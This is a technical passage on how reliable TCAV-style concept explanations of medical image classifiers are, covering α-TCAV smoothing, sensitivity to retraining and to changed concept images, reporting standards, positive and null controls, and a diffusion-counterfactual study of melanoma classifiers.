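Splitting the images makes each vector noisier, because it comes from fewer images. Suppose an image's true sensitivity is 0.1, and estimates based on all the images have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate will be positive 84% of the time. With four batches, the standard deviation of each estimate doubles to 0.2, and it will be positive only 69% of the time. Averaging more runs of this size makes the result steadier, but it settles near 0.69, closer to the neutral value of 0.5.

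In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues propose counting images differently. In ordinary TCAV, each image contributes 1 if its sensitivity S is positive and 0 otherwise. In α-TCAV, it contributes Φ(αS), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. An image whose sensitivity is near zero therefore contributes about 0.5, and a small change in the vector changes its contribution only slightly. α sets how steep the curve is. A very large α gives ordinary TCAV, and an α close to zero gives every image about 0.5.

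For a whole class, they adjust the steepness to each image:

score = average of Φ(κ × S / τ)

Here τ is the standard deviation of that image's sensitivity across repeated draws of the probe images, and κ is a number the analyst chooses. They recommend two settings:

- **κ = 1** gives the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior knowledge about the sensitivity.
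- **κ = 1/√(s − 1)** gives the same expected score as averaging s separate runs, but with no larger variance.

The analyst can estimate τ without training hundreds of vectors. The simplest concept vector is the average activation of the concept images minus the average activation of the random images. To find τ for an image, the analyst takes the dot product of that image's gradient with the activations of each concept image and each random image. The square of τ is the variance of the dot products for the concept images divided by the number of concept images, plus the same quantity for the random images.

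The table uses κ = 1 for the five zebra images. For simplicity, we assume each entry of the vector varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so τ is 0.2 times the length of the image's gradient.

| Image | τ | S with (0.6, 0.8) | Contribution | S with (0.8, 0.6) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.224 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
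| 3 | 0.224 | −0.2 | 0.19 | −0.5 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.141 | −0.1 | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| **Score** | | | **0.65** | | **0.75** |

The change of vector now moves the score by 0.10 instead of 0.20.

Image 2 shows a limit of the method. Its sensitivity is fifty times smaller than image 5's, but it still contributes 0.81 because its τ is also small. With κ = 1, the score measures how certain the analyst can be about each sensitivity's sign, not the size of the effect. As the number of probe images grows, τ shrinks, and even a trivial positive sensitivity contributes almost 1. The contribution of an image whose true sensitivity is exactly zero also remains unstable, since it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 however many probe images the analyst uses, although its variance is a third of what it would be in ordinary TCAV.

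Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 40, 160 or 400 probe images, which they drew 250 times for each setting. Scores from ordinary TCAV varied most between draws. Scores from the version that approximates an average of five runs varied least, and its expected score closely matched the real average. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the smoother score mainly gives a better estimate of each result's uncertainty. Ordinary TCAV's variance also kept falling as the number of images grew, so the plateau that Wenkmann and Garreau describe does not always occur.

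The researchers judged accuracy by comparing the results with those of a concept vector trained on a larger set of images. This measures how much sampling noise affects each method, but not whether the network uses the attribute. Some attributes are also more common in certain species, so a vector for the attribute may partly represent the species. When the researchers used a reference vector that gave each species equal weight, κ = 1 lost its advantage and the flatter setting was generally more reliable. They stress that smoothing cannot remove this kind of confounding.

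The α-TCAV paper advises training one vector on all the available images, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting the images between runs. Averaging several runs helps when the score is a count of signs, but α-TCAV can give the same expected score from a single vector. With only one vector, the analyst has no repeated scores for a t-test but can still test the score by shuffling the labels.

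### Changes to the concept images

Repeated runs with new random images don't test how the score would respond to changes in the concept images. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, found that small changes to the concept images, some designed to mislead, could make an important concept look unimportant or an irrelevant one look important.

Plain random noise was sometimes enough to change the score substantially. The test for stripes and zebras used a version of the score that averages the sizes of the sensitivities instead of counting their signs. Adding noise to the striped images lowered this score from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer, but by no more than 0.08 in the three others. The reported margin of error for the 0.90 was only 0.01, so an analyst who looked only at that margin would have thought the score very reliable.

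Medical concept images often come from old atlases or compressed files, so they can be noisy or blurred. An analyst can add mild noise, compress the images or crop them slightly, then compute the score again. If the score changes much more than it does between ordinary runs, the result depends on image quality as well as the concept.

Stability can also vary from concept to concept. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) describes a different explanation method and reports repeated runs of it on the same unchanged retinal images. In one version of the method, the importance of "lesion" was the most repeatable on two of the data sets, while that of "optic disc" varied especially widely on one of them. An analyst therefore should not assume from one stable concept that the rest of the list is equally stable.

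### Retraining the model

All the checks so far concern one trained model. Developers usually start training from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data can end up using concepts differently. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested this on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, rather than on images. Their network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second extracts from 84 recordings, each about a day long.

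They tested three concepts: irregular spacing between heartbeats, abnormal beats, and closeness to a change of rhythm. For each concept in each of three layers, they trained 200 vectors on different samples of up to 300 extracts with the concept and 300 without, along with 200 comparison vectors on random labels. Eight of the nine results were significant in a permutation test with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

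Irregular beats are typical of atrial fibrillation, so the vectors might have represented the disease itself. To rule this out, the researchers retrained them only on extracts without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results stayed the same, one changed direction, one lost significance and one gained it.

They then trained four more copies of the network, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data, and repeated the controlled analysis. They report that three of the nine results replicated in all five networks, four were significant in opposite directions in different networks, and two were inconclusive. For example, closeness to a change of rhythm had a positive effect in the first layer of two networks and a negative effect in the other three.

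The count of three is one too high, because the researchers' rule required a result to be significant in all five networks and one of the three was not significant in the original network. The rule for reversals was easy to meet, since it required a significant opposite result in only one network. All four reversals remain if at least two networks must disagree with the original, but only two remain if at least three must. With 200 vectors per test, some of the opposing effects may also be very small. Jennah and colleagues present the results as evidence that reversals can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

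The same problem can occur with medical images. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.318 between the TCAV results of melanoma classifiers that had the same design but different random starting points.

Each retrained copy's score can be correct even when the copies disagree. A hospital that uses a single fixed model mainly needs to know about that model. Retraining matters for claims about a type of network or a data set, or when the developer plans to update the model. A concept score from the old version may not apply to the new one, so the developer should repeat the audit after each update.

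### What to report

Readers can judge a score only if they know how many tests the analyst ran and what happened to any missing results. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), for example, averages the final TCAV score over only the layers that passed the significance test. Suppose a concept scores 0.52, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.80 in five layers, and only the last score is significant. The reported score would be 0.80, although the average over all five is 0.56. Kim and colleagues are more open about omissions, and mark the omitted vectors with asterisks in their charts.

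A report should include at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Images | The number and source of the concept images, and the number of random images per run |
| Runs | How many there were, and the average and spread of the scores |
| Layers | Which ones the analyst chose, whether they chose them in advance, and the result for each |
| Comparison | Whether the test used 0.5, random concepts or shuffled labels, and the spread of any random scores |
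| Correction | The method and the total number of tests, including unpublished ones |
| Models | How many trained copies the analyst tested |
| Failed concepts | The name of each one and the check it failed |

A failed check supports different conclusions depending on why it failed. If the vector cannot detect rulers, the concept "ruler" has not been tested. If its scores point in opposite directions in different layers, the result is inconclusive. If the vector detects rulers but its scores resemble those of random concepts, the analyst has found no clear effect, though a small one may exist.

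## Testing the method on classifiers whose answer is known

A concept score can agree with medical textbooks, stay the same over hundreds of runs and still be wrong. This can happen, for example, when a vector named "streaks" points partly towards melanoma.

Researchers can expose errors in an explanation method by testing it on a classifier whose answer they already know. A *positive control* is a classifier trained to detect one known concept, so a working method should rank that concept first. A *null classifier* is trained on shuffled labels, so it has no real relationship between images and labels to learn. The method's output for the null classifier shows how strong a result can look when there is nothing to find.

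### Pictures with captions

Kim and colleagues included a test of this kind when they introduced TCAV. They wrote a caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on these images, varying how often the captions were correct. The captions ranged from always correct, with the word "cab" on every picture of a cab, to always replaced by a random word such as "rabbit".

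Each network could learn to recognise the picture, the caption or both. To estimate which it had learned, the team measured its accuracy on images without captions. They also trained concept vectors for the pictures and for the captions. For the caption vectors, they used captioned images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

The TCAV scores followed this approximate truth closely. For cabs, all four networks classified images accurately without captions, and the picture scored higher than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the picture's score both rose as the training captions became less reliable.

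The accuracy test gives only an approximate ground truth, because a network that classifies uncaptioned pictures correctly may still use captions when they are present. For example, it may recognise an uncaptioned cab but classify the same cab as a cucumber when the caption reads "cucumber". Testing on pictures with the wrong caption would have shown whether this happens. The two concepts were also unusually easy to separate, since a line of text looks nothing like a cab, whereas many signs of skin disease resemble one another and occur together.

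The team then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the two most extreme networks. In each task, a participant saw four images with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

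This is good evidence that heatmaps are hard to read, but it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, since no participant saw a TCAV score. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been reasonable, because a network trained on perfectly reliable captions could have used both the picture and the caption.

### Shortcuts that are not on the list

A later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), did show people TCAV scores. The researchers trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. The model then had to assign more than 85% of these images to the class associated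 with the shortcut. For normal models, the figure had to stay below 10%.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were on the concept list, but it missed the blur even when the blur was listed. It raised no false alarms for normal models, whereas heatmaps often highlighted a tag that the model did not use. When the list contained only the other concepts, the team found no significant difference between the scores of a model that relied on a shortcut and a normal one. Their test can miss a difference when there are few scores, but an auditor looking at the same scores would probably miss it too.

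The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier with a shortcut, people who saw TCAV scores gave a median rating of 2 if the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts and 3 if not. People who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4 in both cases.

Positive controls test a method under favourable conditions because the researchers know which concepts to put on the list, as they did for the biases planted in skin histopathology.

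### Known directions inside the network

Even when the right concept is on the list, its vector may point in the wrong direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this by adding timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and brightening 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They had each image with and without the change, so they could find the concept's true direction by subtracting one set of activations from the other.

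They compared the true direction with the usual concept vector, taken from a linear classifier, and with the simpler difference between the average activations of images with and without the concept. The difference of averages was closer to the true direction in every layer of the network they examined most closely, although the linear classifier was better at telling the two sets of images apart.

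A good classifier can give a poor concept direction. Suppose the concept raises the first of two activations by 1 and leaves the second alone, while the photograph's brightness adds the same amount to both. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the brightness, so the best classifier has the weights 1 and −1. Scaled to unit length, these weights give the concept vector (0.71, −0.71), but the concept's true direction is (1, 0).

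Now suppose the gradient of a class output is (0, −1) for every image. The output ignores the first activation, so its true sensitivity to the concept is 0. But its sensitivity along the classifier's vector is 0.71, so the TCAV score is 1. In a similar simulation, Pahde and colleagues found that the result depended on the direction of the unrelated variation, and concluded that TCAV scores from such vectors can be arbitrary.

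They also generated pictures of ten classes of bird, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a particular shape, with the other parts chosen at random. An accurate network has to use the defining part, so its score should be far from 0.5. With the difference of averages, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, but with the usual vectors this happened in only one. However, a score of 0 would also have counted as perfect, even though it would mean that the defining part counts against its own class.

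The most convincing evidence comes from using the vectors to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty for sensitivity to the timestamp's vector, then tested them on images that all had timestamps. In one network, the repair raised accuracy on these images from 28% to between 30% and 37% with the usual vectors and to 69% with the difference of averages, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 80%. In a network of another design, the same repair raised accuracy only from 55% to 61%.

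The difference of averages removes variation unrelated to the concept, such as the brightness in the example, but not anything that usually accompanies the concept, such as melanoma in images of streaks.

### Association and intervention

Separating two concepts that occur together requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* with pictures of a single red or green bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones.

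Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, and that 90% of the horizontal bars are red and 90% of the vertical bars are green. A network that uses only orientation will classify 90% of the red bars and 10% of the green bars as horizontal. This difference of 0.8 shows a strong association between colour and the network's output. But recolouring a red bar green doesn't change the output, so the effect of colour is zero.

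Goyal and colleagues call the effect of such a change the *causal concept effect*:

effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the model's output for an image I, and E is the average over images. The term do(C = 1) means that someone gives the image the concept, as opposed to picking images that already have it. They trained networks on differently biased sets of bars and compared the effect of recolouring with the TCAV score:

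| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

A TCAV score does not measure effect size, so the last two columns need not match. But the score was 1.00 both for a network that ignored colour and for one that relied on it heavily, so an auditor could not use it to tell the two networks apart.

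Yeh and colleagues describe TCAV as capturing association and the causal concept effect as capturing causation. This slightly understates TCAV, which measures the effect of a small step in the activations. The association comes from the example images, which can mix colour with orientation.

Removing the streaks from a photograph of a mole is harder than recolouring a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. These are also called counterfactual images, but here the edit changes a chosen concept, whether or not the classifier's answer changes.

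The result depends on how well the generator works. For the most biased set of bars, generating both images from scratch gave an effect of 0.59, almost exactly the true 0.58. Editing existing images with the same generative model gave only 0.30.

Goyal and colleagues suggested two checks on the generator and tried them on pictures of coloured digits. Changing the digit should have a large effect, and it did (0.152, where the maximum is 0.2). Changing an irrelevant mark, which appeared on a random half of the images, should have almost no effect, and the effect was 0.003. Failing these checks would be a clear reason to doubt the generator's other estimates, though passing them doesn't prove that those estimates are right.

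### Seven signs of melanoma

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues combined these ideas to test concept explanations of melanoma classifiers. Their concepts were the items on the seven-point checklist that dermatologists use to assess suspicious moles: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures (visible blood vessels), pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures.

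The researchers trained a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise, on skin images from the public collection ISIC 2020. The model takes a value from 0 to 1 for each of the seven concepts. To test a concept, they raised its value from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six values, the starting noise and the intended overall colour the same. They then measured how much a classifier's output changed.

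The generator had to be fixed before it could be used. At first, about 80% of a set of test images had colours that almost never occur in real skin images. The researchers traced this to the average colour of the starting noise, and adjusting that colour reduced the share to between 7% and 13%.

They also checked whether each control changed its intended concept, using a second concept model that had not supplied the generator's labels. Four of the seven controls, those for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures, each raised its intended concept more than any other control did.

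Rahman and colleagues wrote each decision rule into their code before running the corresponding test. They started from four sets of concept values, two taken from real benign and malignant images and two from artificial prototypes. Under the original rule, a positive control passed if its own concept had the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of the four sets. For the null classifier, the largest effect had to be less than a quarter of the typical value for melanoma classifiers.

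### Why the original controls failed

For the original positive controls, the researchers trained one classifier to detect pigmentation and another to detect the blue-whitish veil. Each learned to separate the quarter of the training images with the highest values for its concept from the quarter with the lowest. The pigmentation classifier passed in all four sets, but the veil classifier failed in all four, so the method was not valid by its own rule.

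The veil classifier was badly designed. Only 41 of the 33,126 images had a veil value of 0.5 or more, so the top quarter consisted mostly of images with almost no veil. The top and bottom quarters differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, compared with 1.22 in vascular structures and 1.12 in pigment network, the last in the opposite direction. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups more easily by using vascular structures than by using veil.

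The generated images were consistent with this explanation. Adding either vascular structures or pigmentation raised the classifier's output by 4.9, while adding a veil raised it by only 1.2. The method may have correctly described a classifier that had learned the wrong concept. But the generator was also poor at producing veils, so this test can't show how much of the failure was due to the classifier.

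TCAV passed with the same veil classifier in six of eight combinations of layer, example images and test images. This should not count in its favour, because the researchers had chosen TCAV's example images using the same veil values. The vector and the classifier could therefore both have represented blood vessels under the name "veil".

### Matching on the other six concepts

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls for the four concepts that the generator handled well. They paired each image that had a high value for the concept with one that had a low value but the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six concepts. In the training pairs, the high-value and low-value images differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the concept itself and by at most 0.16 in any other concept.

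They trained 16 classifiers, four for each concept. Three of each four were ResNet-50s, a common type of convolutional network, with different random starting points. The fourth was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence.

For comparison, the researchers also tried a simple linear model that uses neither generated images nor activations. It predicts the classifier's output on real images from their seven concept values and their average colour. The last column gives the average rank correlation between the results for classifiers of the same design with different random starting points:

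| Method | Concepts recovered | Agreement between retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 16 of 16 | 0.883 |
| Linear model on real images | 16 of 16 | 0.976 |
| TCAV, the team's own version | 11 of 16 | 0.318 |
| TCAV, from the software library Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.209 |

TCAV failed with all four vision transformers and with one of the three ResNets for pigmentation. On ResNets alone, it recovered 11 of 12 concepts, so most of its disadvantage comes from the vision transformers. This may be partly because the researchers computed the vectors by averaging activations over all positions in the image, while a standard vision transformer computes its final answer from a single extra position.

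The choice of layers probably also hurt TCAV. Half the tests on ResNets used a layer followed only by linear operations, so each score was either 0 or 1. Such scores are hard to rank, which may help explain the low agreement. Captum's default version used only the last of the chosen layers, and 96% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1. Rahman and colleagues accept that their result applies only to the versions and layers they tested, and suggest the vectors proposed by Pahde and colleagues might do better.

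The perfect result for generated images is also weaker evidence than 16 successes would suggest. The four classifiers for each concept were trained on the same image pairs, so the 16 successes are closer to four independent tests. The same model also supplied both the concept values used to build the pairs and the generator's labels. If that model mislabeled dark hair as pigment network, the error would affect both the classifier and the generator, and they would still agree.

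The researchers therefore rebuilt the pairs with values from their second concept model. Generated images recovered all 12 concepts in these controls, which covered pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation. For regression structures, they found only 37 pairs, below the minimum of 50 they had set in advance. They did not run TCAV on the new classifiers.

### Classifiers with nothing to find

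Positive controls show whether a method finds a concept that is there, but not how often it finds one that isn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions.

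The paper describes similar results for neural networks. For example, a simple classifier predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive from the activations of a language model with random weights. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a network with random weights and comparing the results.

Another comparison uses shuffled labels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, found this test reported only for methods that score individual input features, such as heatmap methods, but noted that it could work for other kinds of explanation.

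Rahman and colleagues began with one null classifier, which was trained on shuffled melanoma labels and so was unable to recognize melanoma. Its largest concept effect was 2.3% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers when measured with generated images, and 83% when measured with TCAV.

The comparison was unfair to TCAV because the null classifier's output hardly varied from image to image. Its standard deviation was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers, so any change in its output was bound to be small, whereas TCAV counts only the signs of sensitivities, not their sizes. After the researchers divided each effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's output, the figure for generated images rose from 2.3% to 47%, well above the original rule's 25% limit.

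They then trained 17 more null classifiers, and the generated images produced apparent findings in these too. Across all 18, 13% of the tests showed a significant positive effect. Five of the null classifiers would have passed as positive controls, four for pigmentation and one for pigment network.

There are two likely reasons. The networks had already learned from everyday photographs to respond to colours and textures, and shuffling the melanoma labels doesn't undo that. The significance test also treats each series of generated images as a separate observation, so it can show that one network reliably responds to darker pigment but not that the response is related to melanoma.

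Rahman and colleagues found a better way to separate real controls from null classifiers:

margin = (effect of the target concept − largest effect of any other concept) / standard deviation of the classifier's output on real images

Suppose adding a pigment network raises a classifier's output by 6, the next largest effect is 2, and the standard deviation is 2.5. The margin is then (6 − 2) / 2.5 = 1.6. A null classifier with effects of 0.3 and 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would have a margin of only 0.2, even though its target concept also ranks first.

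All eight controls for pigment network, all eight for vascular structures and seven of the eight for pigmentation had larger margins than any null classifier. The four controls for regression structures had margins between −0.06 and 0.04, so they had barely passed the earlier test. Since the researchers devised the margin after seeing the results, it still needs testing on new classifiers.

Whether a concept passes also depends on the type of null. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares each finding with the 95th percentile of results from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. It rejects shuffling a concept's values across positions because this destroys the concept's smoothness, so every smooth concept passes easily.

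Pfau and colleagues test concept vectors for images by shuffling the labels of the concept images. This tests whether those images share something that affects the output, but not whether the network learned to use that feature from real diagnoses. A null classifier does test this, but training one requires the original training data or something close to it.

### The real melanoma classifiers

Rahman and colleagues then applied their method to ordinary melanoma classifiers. Adding pigmentation raised the melanoma output of all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 and all six trained on a second collection. The six original ISIC 2020 classifiers had an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations, about four times the average for null classifiers. But the 95th percentile for null classifiers was 0.88, which is close to the original classifiers' average. With only 18 null classifiers, the smallest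 possible p-value was 1/19, or about 0.053.

The meaning of "pigmentation" in this result is also unclear. When the researchers raised the pigmentation value, the second concept model's score for veil rose by 7.2 standard deviations and its score for pigmentation by only 3.2. A later analysis attributed 3% to 18% of the effect to the veil and larger shares to pigmentation and colour. However, the concepts and colours in that analysis explained at most 29% of the variation in the classifiers' outputs, so other changes in the images may have mattered more.

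No clinician judged the generated images or labelled the images used to train the control classifiers. Both concept models learned from the expert labels in derm7pt, so they may share errors. The researchers compared the second model with expert labels from another hospital. It recognised streaks, regression structures and veils well, but could barely tell atypical pigment networks from typical ones, with an AUC of 0.58 (guessing gives 0.5). A classifier that passes as a control for "pigment network" may therefore have learned something that a dermatologist would name differently. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, by contrast, dermatologists described the changes.

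### When concepts occur together

Generated images and the linear model both recovered all 16 matched controls, but they gave different results for the real melanoma classifiers. In the linear model, vascular structures had the strongest association with a melanoma prediction in all six original classifiers, while regression structures had a negative association. With generated images, vascular structures had little effect on average, and regression structures clearly made a melanoma prediction more likely.

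The matched controls can't show whether association or intervention is right. Matching makes the other six concepts almost equally common in both groups, so the two should give nearly the same answer, as they do when red and green bars are equally common in both classes. In real skin images, the concepts occur together, and the two answers can differ. Passing on matched controls shows only that a method works when the concepts are already separate.

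The problem affects more than the linear model. Adding vascular structures to the generated images weakened other concepts, which seems to have hidden part of the classifiers' response to blood vessels. The researchers could not explain why the two methods gave opposite signs for regression structures.

A harder test keeps the correlation between concept and class but still has a known answer. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, more often in one class than in the other. They could add or remove the object without changing the rest of the image, so they knew its true effect on the classifier. When 60% of the bathrooms and 40% of the showers contained the object, its true effect was 0.13 and the TCAV score was 0.72. At 99% and 1%, the true effect was 0.69 and the TCAV score was 1.00.

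A team could do the same in dermatology by pasting rulers or plasters mainly onto images that show streaks. Pahde and colleagues have already cut such artefacts out of real skin images and pasted them onto others. This would be harder with a sign such as an atypical pigment network, which is part of the lesion itself. A generator would have to add it, and dermatologists would have to confirm that the result looks like an atypical network and that nothing else has changed.
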